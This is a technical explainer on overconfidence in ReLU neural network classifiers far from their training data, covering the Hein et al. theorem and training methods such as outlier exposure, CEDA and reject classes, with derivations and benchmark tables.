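# Training ReLU classifiers for low confidence on noise and adversarially optimized inputs

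## Why is a ReLU network confident about inputs unlike its training data?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns probabilities to a fixed list of classes. If it has learned ten kinds of object, it has no class for anything else, so it also gives a picture of television static ten probabilities that sum to one. Ideally, these would be about equal, indicating that the network has no basis for choosing a class. In practice, one class often gets nearly all of the probability. For networks built from ReLU units, long the standard kind, part of the explanation is a short geometric argument.

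### Confidence, and two ways to score it

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence on $x$. It is at least $1/K$, and equals $1/K$ only when all the logits are equal, which gives the uniform prediction. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, these gaps need not be large for confidence to be high. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives 95% confidence and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%.

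Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean confidence of 91%. That number makes no sense as a probability of being right, because noise has no correct digit. But real digits usually got even higher confidence, so a threshold on confidence could filter out much of the noise. A classifier's confidence can therefore be far too high on unfamiliar inputs and still rank them tolerably well against familiar ones.

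The usual measure of the ordering is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input, one from the source that the classifier is meant to handle, gets higher confidence than a random outlier. Suppose a digit classifier gives three digits confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and gives two letters of the alphabet 0.90 and 0.60. The digit has higher confidence in five of the six digit-letter pairs (the exception is 0.70 against 0.90), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance level is 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every outlier gets higher confidence than every in-distribution input, and this does happen in practice.

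FPR95 is closer than AUROC to what someone running a filter would care about. It is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, so lower is better. If 95 of 100 in-distribution digits and 30 of 200 outlier letters reach a confidence of 0.6, FPR95 is 0.15. FPR95 can be much harsher than AUROC because a few hard in-distribution images will lower the threshold for all inputs.

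### Linear regions

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes $\max(0, t)$: it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The other usual parts of such a network (fully connected layers, convolutions, skip connections, average pooling) are affine, meaning that they multiply by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. Now fix which ReLUs are on and which are off. Each one then either copies its input or outputs zero, and the whole network collapses into a single affine map

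$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where $V$ has one row for each class. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear region.

For example, a network with one input and two hidden units can compute $f(x) = 3\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x-2)$. Its slope is 0 to the left of 0, 3 between 0 and 2, and 1 everywhere to the right of 2, because neither hidden unit switches on or off beyond that point.

The argument in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018; published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019) starts from two properties of these regions. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, so a region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. There are also finitely many regions, since $N$ hidden units have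 at most $2^N$ on/off patterns. Both properties still hold if the network also uses max pooling or leaky ReLUs (which shrink negative numbers instead of zeroing them).

For any input $x$ other than the origin, the points $\alpha x$ form a ray from the origin as the factor $\alpha$ grows. For an image, moving along this ray increases the brightness. The ray cannot return to a region it has left, because each region is convex and would have to contain all the points in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them.

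In that last region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$ and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The gap between classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$\alpha\langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle + (a_k - a_l),$$

a straight line in $\alpha$. Bending it would take a unit that switches on or off, and none does out there.

### The theorem

Hein and colleagues' result follows almost immediately. Suppose no two rows of $V$ are identical in any linear region. Then for almost every $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha$ and a class $k$ such that the classifier's confidence in $k$ at $\alpha x$ is at least $1 - \epsilon$. That confidence tends to 1 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The proof has three steps.

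1. Choose $\alpha$ large enough that the ray has entered its last region, with rows $v_k$ and offsets $a_k$.
2. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Since the rows differ, two classes can tie only if $x$ lies exactly on the hyperplane $\langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle = 0$. There are finitely many such hyperplanes and they have no volume, hence "almost every".
3. Divide the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{k^*}(\alpha x)}$. The confidence becomes

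$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\left(\alpha\langle v_{k^*} - v_l,\, x\rangle + a_{k^*} - a_l\right)}}.$$

Every inner product in the sum is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the fraction tends to 1.

The condition on the rows is weak. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless its output is constant. The proof needs less than they assume. Only regions that extend to infinity matter, and two identical rows are a problem only if their classes both score higher than all the others.

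Suppose a classifier has ten classes and its top logit leads each of the other nine by the same amount $g$. Its confidence is then $1/(1 + 9e^{-g})$, which reaches 99.9% at $g = \ln 8991 \approx 9.1$. If the lead starts at zero and grows by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$ along the ray, confidence reaches 99.9% at $\alpha \approx 18$.

Dividing all the logits by a constant temperature $T$ before the softmax, a standard correction for overconfident classifiers, slows the growth by a factor of $T$ but does not stop it. The last column shows the same ray with $T = 10$.

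| Factor $\alpha$ | Lead $g$ | Confidence, $T = 1$ | Confidence, $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.451 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.943 | 0.155 |
| 18.2 | 9.1 | 0.999 | 0.216 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| 182 | 91 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

So the temperature only increases the distance needed to reach a given confidence by a factor of ten. Rejecting inputs below some confidence doesn't help either, because confidence along the ray eventually exceeds any threshold short of 1. The problem doesn't seem specific to this score, since *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the limit argument to other uncertainty measures, including several that combine the outputs of multiple ReLU networks.

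Classifiers don't have to be confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network's prediction approaches uniform there, because its units respond only to inputs near stored training points, so all of its logits approach zero.

The theorem doesn't specify how far from the training data an input must be, so "eventually" could mean just past the data or a million times further. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, criticize arguments from finitely many regions for this reason. They fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained ReLU networks along rays outside the training range, and the lines explained over 99% of the variance every time. For very wide two-layer networks, they also proved that the deviation from a straight line shrinks like $1/\alpha$. Their networks did regression with squared loss,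 so these results don't transfer directly to softmax classifiers, but they suggest that the linear regime can begin close to the data.

Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation does not prevent this overconfidence. The digit classifier that was 91% confident on noise used GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that the theorem does not strictly cover. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks on a parabola, and the outputs of 14 grew without bound in both directions.

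### Inputs with a limit and inputs without one

The theorem applies only if the input can be scaled up far enough, which some kinds of data allow. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and a date. The scan stays within its usual range while the date keeps growing, so they extend the theorem to the case where only some coordinates increase. They fold the fixed coordinates into the first layer's offsets, which leaves a smaller ReLU network whose whole input grows. The condition on the rows must then hold for this smaller network, so the result does not cover a network that ignores the date. ReLU networks behave similarly on unbounded low-dimensional data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compares binary classifiers on two-dimensional data and reports that every fully connected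 ReLU model gave extreme probabilities outside the training distribution, while nonparametric Bayesian models stayed around 0.5.

Images are different, because each pixel lies between 0 and 1 and the ray soon runs into the wall of the box. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply there directly. Whether plain networks are overconfident inside the box is then an empirical question, and most of the experiments on it use four datasets:

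- MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds over 600,000 colour images of digits cropped to 32 by 32 pixels, of which TensorFlow lists 73,257 in the standard training set and 26,032 in the test set.
- CIFAR-10, as described by its co-creator Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images, also 32 by 32, in ten classes.
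- CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over 100 classes, which makes it a harder task.

Hein and colleagues trained ordinary networks on datasets including CIFAR-10 and MNIST, then tested them on noise images that had been blurred and rescaled to fill the pixel range. The CIFAR-10 model had a mean confidence of 0.825 on this noise, compared with 0.949 on real test images and 0.1 for a uniform prediction. A threshold that accepts 95% of real images would also accept about 82% of the noise (an FPR95 of 0.818), even though the AUROC of 0.827 looks passable. The MNIST model did far better, with a mean confidence of 0.463 on noise and an AUROC of 0.998, so the severity of the problem varies considerably between tasks.

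They also tested the theorem's construction directly by multiplying uniform random images by a factor $\alpha$ and raising it until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped every pixel to the allowed range to make the images valid again, and on each dataset at least 98.7% of the clipped images still got over 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, clipping leaves nearly nine in ten pixel values at their maximum, so the CIFAR-10 model was confident about images that were close to white squares.

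The mechanism in the theorem probably doesn't cause most of the ordinary overconfidence on images, though its share is unclear. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, object that "far" should mean unfamiliar images with normal pixel values, not ordinary images with the brightness turned up. They trained a standard convolutional network on each of five image datasets, used the other four as outliers, and divided the shortfall from a perfect AUROC among its causes. Outliers landing in the softmax layer's high-confidence outer zones, together with ambiguity between the training classes, accounted for 4.2 percentage points on average. Another 7.4 points came from feature overlap, where the last hidden layer maps an outlier to the same place as a training image. The split depends on their density estimate for that layer, so the exact numbers are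 somewhat uncertain.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that predictions on high-dimensional inputs tend to move towards a cautious constant as the inputs become less familiar. With balanced classes, that constant is the uniform prediction. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed offsets dominate the output. This tendency isn't reliable, however. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was more confident on noise (0.825) than on photographs of classrooms (0.738), although noise is surely less familiar. Kang and colleagues also name inputs optimized to mislead the network as an exception.

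### Changing the network or changing its training

One response is to change the network's architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably dominates the original ones far from the data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that in infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, one layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the data. Bounded logits would keep confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, but with ten classes, a bound that lets one logit exceed the others by 9.1 still permits 99.9% confidence.

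Hein and colleagues changed the training instead of the architecture, even though they think only a new architecture can remove the problem in the limit. They considered adding a generative model to estimate how probable an image is, but decided against it because other researchers had just found such models assigning high density to images from the wrong dataset. Instead, they proposed training the network on both the usual labeled images and inputs that certainly belong to no class, and penalizing it for being confident about the latter. The result is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies, and the gains to look for are inside the box that contains all images.

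## How do you train a classifier to be unsure?

Ordinary training data doesn't teach a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs, because every image has a label and the loss falls whenever the network puts more probability on that label. Training outliers, which are added inputs that belong to no class, need their own target, usually the uniform prediction.

### The objective

The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for an image $x$ with label $y$ equals $-\log p_y(x)$. It is zero when the label gets all of the probability and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. The methods in this family add a second term:

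$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{out}}\big[\ell(z)\big].$$

The first average is over labeled images, and the second is over training outliers $z$. The function $\ell$ is the low-confidence loss, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed this objective for recognizing unfamiliar images, crediting earlier work that had used a similar penalty for other purposes. Some of their outliers came from a generative network trained alongside the classifier, but the objective works with outliers from any source. Three more groups published versions of it in the last two months of 2018. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, used images from classes outside the task. Hendrycks, Mazeika and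 Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used large collections of real images and texts, and others adopted their name for the method, outlier exposure (OE). Hein and colleagues used noise in a method they called confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Their stronger variant, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), replaces each noise image with the highest-confidence input that a search finds near it.

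Two forms of $\ell$ are common. CEDA and ACET use the largest log-confidence, while OE uses the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution:

$$\ell_{\max}(z) = \max_k \log p_k(z), \qquad \ell_{\text{unif}}(z) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z).$$

Lee and colleagues' version, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, is $\ell_{\text{unif}}$ minus the constant $\log K$, so it trains the network identically.

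Suppose a three-class network gives an outlier the logits $(2, 0, 0)$. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The loss $\ell_{\max}$ is $\log 0.787 = -0.24$, and $\ell_{\text{unif}}$, the average of the three negative log probabilities, is $(0.24 + 2.24 + 2.24)/3 = 1.57$. Both losses are lowest at the uniform prediction, where $\ell_{\max} = -\log 3 = -1.10$ and $\ell_{\text{unif}} = \log 3 = 1.10$.

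The weight $\lambda$ is a matter of judgment. Hein and colleagues set it to 1 by filling half of every training batch with noise. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, chosen so that accuracy would hardly change. Lee and colleagues tuned it between 0 and 2 using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, which assumes some knowledge of the outliers the classifier will face. If some classes are much more common than others, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest replacing the target $1/K$ with the class frequencies.

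### How each loss changes the logits

Since $\log p_k = f_k - \log\sum_r e^{f_r}$, and the derivative of the last term with respect to $f_k$ is $p_k$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{unif}}}{\partial f_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\max}}{\partial f_k} = \mathbb{1}[k = m] - p_k,$$

where $m$ is the leading class and $\mathbb{1}[k=m]$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction. For the logits $(2,0,0)$ the gradients are $(0.454, -0.227, -0.227)$ and $(0.213, -0.107, -0.107)$, so both losses lower the first logit and raise the other two.

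They differ in when they act strongly. With ten classes, the downward force on the leading logit depends on confidence as follows:

| Confidence on the outlier | Force from $\ell_{\text{unif}}$ | Force from $\ell_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.001 |

The cross-entropy form corrects the most confident outputs most strongly, and its gradient fades as the output becomes uniform. The maximum form does the reverse. It produces almost no gradient for an outlier with 99.9% confidence, which is exactly the kind of input that training should correct. Near uniform, it still pushes down the leading class, so a step of ordinary size can overshoot and put another class in front, which the next step then pushes down.

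In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) switched ACET to the cross-entropy form because they had found the maximum form "more difficult to optimize". They don't explain why it was more difficult. Either end of the table could explain the difficulty, but the weak gradient at high confidence seems a particular problem for ACET, which searches for highly confident inputs.

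### The best possible prediction

The objective produces low confidence on the training outliers and also determines what an ideal network would output where outliers and real images overlap.

Fix an input $x$. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of in-distribution inputs there (roughly, how often they fall near $x$), $p_{\text{in}}(x,y)$ the share of that density with label $y$, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of training outliers. If the network gives class $y$ the probability $q_y$, then under the cross-entropy form $x$ contributes

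$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K} w_y \log q_y, \qquad w_y = p_{\text{in}}(x,y) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

to the objective. At the minimum, the ratio $w_y/q_y$ must be the same for every class. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a class with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio would reduce the sum. So $q_y$ is proportional to $w_y$, and because the probabilities sum to one,

$$q_y^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x,y) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

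*Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) builds a classifier around this formula by modeling both densities explicitly. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that the formula is also the optimum for OE, which models neither density.

With ten classes, $\lambda = 1$, equal in-distribution and outlier densities, and an input whose label would be certain if it were in-distribution, the best confidence is $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$. If outliers are ten times as dense at that input, it falls to 0.18, and if in-distribution inputs are ten times as dense, it rises to 0.92. For ten classes and certain labels, the best confidence depends only on the ratio of $\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}$ to $p_{\text{in}}$, so a threshold of 0.2 rejects the inputs for which that ratio is more than eight.

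The formula becomes easier to read with $r(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)/\big(p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\big)$, the probability that $x$ is in-distribution if outliers are $\lambda$ times as common as in-distribution inputs. Then

$$q_y^*(x) = r(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}.$$

The network's confidence thus combines uncertainty about whether an image is in-distribution with uncertainty about its label, and confidence alone can't distinguish the two. With ten classes, a confidence of 0.3 could come from an image that is certainly in-distribution and whose most likely label has probability 0.3. It could also come from an image that has an even chance of being an outlier and whose most likely label would have probability 0.5 if the image were in-distribution.

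The maximum form has a different optimum. Suppose again that the label is certain, and let $q$ be the probability that the network gives it. No other class should get more than $q$, since that would worsen both terms. The contribution of $x$ is $(\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x) - p_{\text{in}}(x)) \log q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$ if $p_{\text{in}}(x) > \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and at $q = 1/K$ if $p_{\text{in}}(x) < \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$. When the two sides are equal, the ideal confidence jumps between these values, while under the cross-entropy form it passes smoothly through 0.55. This only matters where the two densities overlap, which may be why *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) describes the difference between the losses as typically minor in practice.

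### Inputs that neither source covers

Where both densities are zero, the formula gives $0/0$. Such an input contributes nothing to the objective, whatever the network predicts for it, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates from other inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend a training distribution of outliers that gives every possible image nonzero density.

Uniform noise satisfies this in theory, but a training run draws only a finite sample of it. Lee and colleagues show that this matters even in two dimensions, using two clusters of labeled points. When they scattered 100 outliers over a square of side 100, the network stayed overconfident in areas around the clusters. When they scattered 100 outliers over a square of side 40, it was confident only on the clusters. A small colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so the gaps between samples are far larger.

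Uniform noise also has a less obvious problem. Its density is constant, so $r(x)$ depends only on $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. For images whose labels are certain, an ideal network trained against uniform noise would rank inputs exactly as a perfect density model would. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this equivalence for a network that only has to separate in-distribution images from uniform noise, and give it as a reason why density models detect outliers poorly. The equivalence doesn't determine how CEDA performs, because Hein and colleagues' blurred noise does not have constant density and real networks are far from ideal. But the choice of outliers still partly defines "unfamiliar", since changing them changes the denominator of the ratio.

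### Adding a reject class

Another approach is to add a class $K+1$ for "none of these" and train the network with ordinary cross-entropy on outliers with this label. For an outlier, the loss is $-\log p_{K+1}(z)$. Gradient descent on this loss pushes the logit of class $K+1$ up and each other logit down in proportion to that class's probability.

With the same weight $\lambda$, the best prediction gives each real class $y$ probability $r(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)$ and the reject class $1 - r(x)$. Dividing the reject class's probability equally among the $K$ real classes gives the optimum for OE. In the example with equal densities, the reject network gives 0.5 to the right class and 0.5 to rejection. Dividing the rejection probability among ten classes raises the right class to 0.55.

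That division loses information, as Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate with one-euro coins. Suppose a network has to name the country that issued a coin from a photograph of one side. One side has a national design and the other is the same for every country, so the right prediction for the common side is uniform. If poker chips are the training outliers, their target is also uniform. Confidence then can't separate a chip from the common side of a coin, though a reject class easily can.

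A reject network provides more than one score for filtering inputs. One is 1 minus the probability of rejection, which estimates $r(x)$ and ignores how clear the label is. Another is the largest probability among the real classes, which depends on both $r(x)$ and how clear the label is. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these scores with OE using the same architecture, training schedule and training outliers, which came from the photograph collection OpenImages. The table gives FPR95. The averages cover seven outlier test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, and "sibling" means the other CIFAR dataset.

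| Training and score | CIFAR-10: average | SVHN | Sibling | CIFAR-100: average | SVHN | Sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 0.530 | 0.479 | 0.604 | 0.676 | 0.755 | 0.806 |
| Uniform target, confidence | 0.152 | 0.096 | 0.541 | 0.350 | 0.474 | 0.846 |
| Reject class, probability not rejected | 0.188 | 0.024 | 0.720 | 0.311 | 0.116 | 0.939 |
| Reject class, largest real-class probability | 0.165 | 0.075 | 0.552 | 0.333 | 0.371 | 0.845 |

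The reject probability is by far the best score on house numbers, which look nothing like the in-distribution photographs. It does worst on the sibling dataset, whose images look much like the in-distribution ones, and where the clarity of the label helps. The three trained rows average 0.195, 0.193 and 0.196 over five combinations of in-distribution data and training outliers, so the choice between a uniform target and a reject class seems to matter little overall.

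Earlier work had favored the uniform target more strongly. Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the only source of outliers, then tested them on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. The reject class had an AUROC of 0.052 and the uniform target 0.318. They attribute the reject class's lower score to overfitting, because a separate class for outliers lets the network memorize what its training outliers look like. But both scores are far below chance, and ordinary training did better, at 0.396. The comparison mainly shows that house numbers don't represent other outliers well. Hendrycks and colleagues used far more diverse outliers and also found a reject class less competitive.

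Dhamija and colleagues object that a reject class requires all outliers to occupy one region of the last hidden layer, whichever real classes they resemble. When they trained a digit classifier with Latin letters as the reject class, many characters from Devanagari, an Indian script, still landed among the digits. The uniform target is less restrictive. If the final layer has no offsets, a hidden layer of all zeros makes every logit zero and the output exactly uniform, so an outlier can share features with a real class as long as those features are weak. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals anyway, which suggests that this solution is easy to reach. Dhamija and colleagues also tried to encourage it directly by adding a loss that shrinks the features of outliers and enlarges those of real images.

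*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) instead favors a reject class because of how it behaves far from the training data. However, a reject class is less convenient to add to an existing classifier. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detection methods on plant disease images, found that adding a class disrupted the features of an already fine-tuned network, so training had to restart from generic pretrained weights. OE leaves the output layer unchanged, so its training could continue from the existing classifier.

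Some of the benefit is possible without a target for the class probabilities on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network with two sets of outputs on shared hidden layers. One classified labeled images, and the other separated in-distribution images from outliers. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's confidence became better at detecting outliers, with average FPR95 falling from 0.530 to 0.293, even though nothing had penalized its confidence on them. Learning to separate outliers had evidently changed the shared features. On CIFAR-100 the same training barely helped (0.676 to 0.672), so it is not a dependable substitute for a low-confidence loss.

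### A softer target

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that the uniform target ignores how an outlier relates to the classes. If the classes are cats, dogs and trucks, a school bus is more like a truck than a cat, but the uniform target gives all three the same probability. They instead use the network's own prediction on the outlier as the target, after dividing its logits by a temperature $T$ above 1 that training adjusts.

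For the logits $(2, 0, 0)$ and $T = 2$, this target is $(0.576, 0.212, 0.212)$. The gradient on the leading logit is the prediction minus the target, $0.787 - 0.576 = 0.211$, which is less than half of the 0.454 that the uniform target would produce. For any fixed $T$ above 1, the prediction and target agree only when all logits are equal. Training on an outlier alone therefore still leads to the uniform prediction, and using this target instead of the uniform one mostly slows the process.

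Wan and colleagues report a lower FPR95 than OE's on every benchmark in their summary. On CIFAR-10, the reduction is about 0.025 for outliers similar to the training classes and for dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-100, it is 0.006 for similar outliers and 0.091 for dissimilar ones. On ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, it is about 0.02 for both.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results because it relies on an upper bound on the gap between average in-distribution and average outlier confidence, and lowering that bound does not necessarily narrow the gap. No prediction has lower confidence than the uniform one, so on the training outliers, the uniform target can narrow the gap only by also reducing confidence on in-distribution images. If the softer target helps, it is probably because it interferes less with the features the classifier needs for its real classes,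 or because it generalizes better to outliers absent from training.

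## Does training on synthetic noise work?

Noise is the easiest kind of training outlier to obtain, because a computer can generate any amount of it and nobody has to check the images for objects the classifier should recognize. But low confidence on noise is only useful if it carries over to other unfamiliar inputs. In experiments so far, it carries over to only some of them.

### The CEDA recipe

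Hein and colleagues prepare their noise and train on it as follows.

1. Draw the raw images. In half of them, every pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The other half are training images with their pixels shuffled, which keeps the mix of pixel values but destroys every shape. Presumably the shuffled images are there so that the network can't recognize an outlier by its unusual colours alone.
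2. Blur each image with a Gaussian filter, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The filter's width (its standard deviation) is between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels. Blurring removes the fine grain and leaves broad light and dark patches.
3. Stretch the pixel values until they span the range from 0 to 1 again, because averaging has reduced the contrast.
4. Fill half of each training batch with these images and apply the low-confidence loss $\ell_{\max}$ to them.

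The baselines were plain networks trained without noise. All the networks used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence by itself, so these baselines are fairly strong. No dataset used to test a network was used in its training.

### How narrow raw noise is

Steps 2 and 3 may look like fussy details, but noise without them is remarkably uniform in the everyday sense of the word. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ pixel values. If a value $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $(u - 0.5)^2$ has mean $1/12$ and variance $1/180$. The squared distance between a noise image and a plain mid-grey image is the sum of 3,072 such terms. Its mean is $3072/12 = 256$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{3072/180} \approx 4.1$. The distance itself is therefore about

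$$\sqrt{256} = 16.0, \quad \text{give or take} \quad \frac{4.1}{2 \times 16} \approx 0.13.$$

Uniform noise samples lie in a thin shell around the centre of the box of valid images, whose corners are 27.7 from the centre. Because the samples are uniform, this shell contains nearly all of the box's volume, but the samples still miss the photographs.

Photographs can also lie at a distance of 16 from mid-grey, but in directions that are unusual for noise. The average brightness of a noise image is within 0.01 of 0.5 about 95% of the time. The average of one colour over an 8 by 8 patch typically differs from 0.5 by only 0.036, so noise images almost never have large bright and dark regions, such as a bright sky over a dark field. In noise, neighbouring pixels differ in each colour by a third of the full range on average, while in photographs they are usually similar.

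Blurring the noise with a filter that treats each color separately raises the correlation between neighboring pixels from zero to about 0.78 at a width of 1.0 and 0.96 at a width of 2.5. It also reduces the contrast to about 28% and 11% of its original value, which is why step 3 stretches it. The result still looks nothing like a photograph, but a network can no longer identify it by its grain.

An older theoretical argument supports using plain uniform noise anyway. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an input where the density of normal data is below some threshold. The remaining inputs form a density level set, and an ideal detector accepts exactly these.

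Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that a network that optimally separates normal images from uniform noise ranks inputs by $p_{\text{in}}$, the density of normal images. If the noise has weight $\lambda$, the best rule is to accept $x$ whenever $p_{\text{in}}(x) > \lambda$, because the noise has density 1 everywhere in the box. The accepted region is therefore a level set of $p_{\text{in}}$ with threshold $\lambda$. The learned region converges to this set as the number of samples grows, provided the classifier is flexible enough.

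However, consistency guarantees a result only in the limit of unlimited data. If each axis of the input space is divided into ten intervals, two dimensions give 100 cells, and a few hundred noise points will reach most of them. CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions give $10^{3072}$ cells, but 100 passes through its 50,000 training images add only about 5 million noise images.

Ruff and colleagues describe the uniform distribution as a default assumption when nothing is known about the anomalies. Several classical detectors make this assumption implicitly. They add that a better-informed assumption can improve detection if it matches the anomalies that occur. This is a reason to use noise with more realistic structure, or the generated images discussed below.

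### What CEDA changed

CEDA works on new noise generated the same way as its training noise. Mean confidence falls to chance level (0.100 on the three ten-class datasets and 0.010 on CIFAR-100), and AUROC is 1.000. But on every dataset except MNIST, a search close to the noise images still finds inputs with very high confidence.

The results on other image sets are more informative. The table shows mean confidence on the outliers, then the AUROC for distinguishing them from in-distribution test images.

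| Trained on | Outliers | Confidence, plain | Confidence, CEDA | AUROC, plain | AUROC, CEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.850 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.872 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.858 | 0.853 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.570 | 0.290 | 0.710 | 0.874 |
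| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.560 | 0.547 | 0.718 | 0.711 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.938 | 0.960 |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.945 | 0.984 |
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| MNIST | Letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.883 | 0.895 |

For the CIFAR-10 model, CEDA cuts the FPR95 on house numbers from 0.783 to 0.146, a large gain from training on images with no content. It doesn't help on the three sets of photographs, where AUROC falls slightly. Averaged over the four outlier sets, AUROC rises from 0.859 to 0.886, entirely because of the gain on house numbers.

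Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on outliers whose image structure is similar to that of the training data. Their examples are letters for a classifier trained on digits and classrooms for one trained on CIFAR-10. They don't test why this happens, so the rest of this explanation is interpretation.

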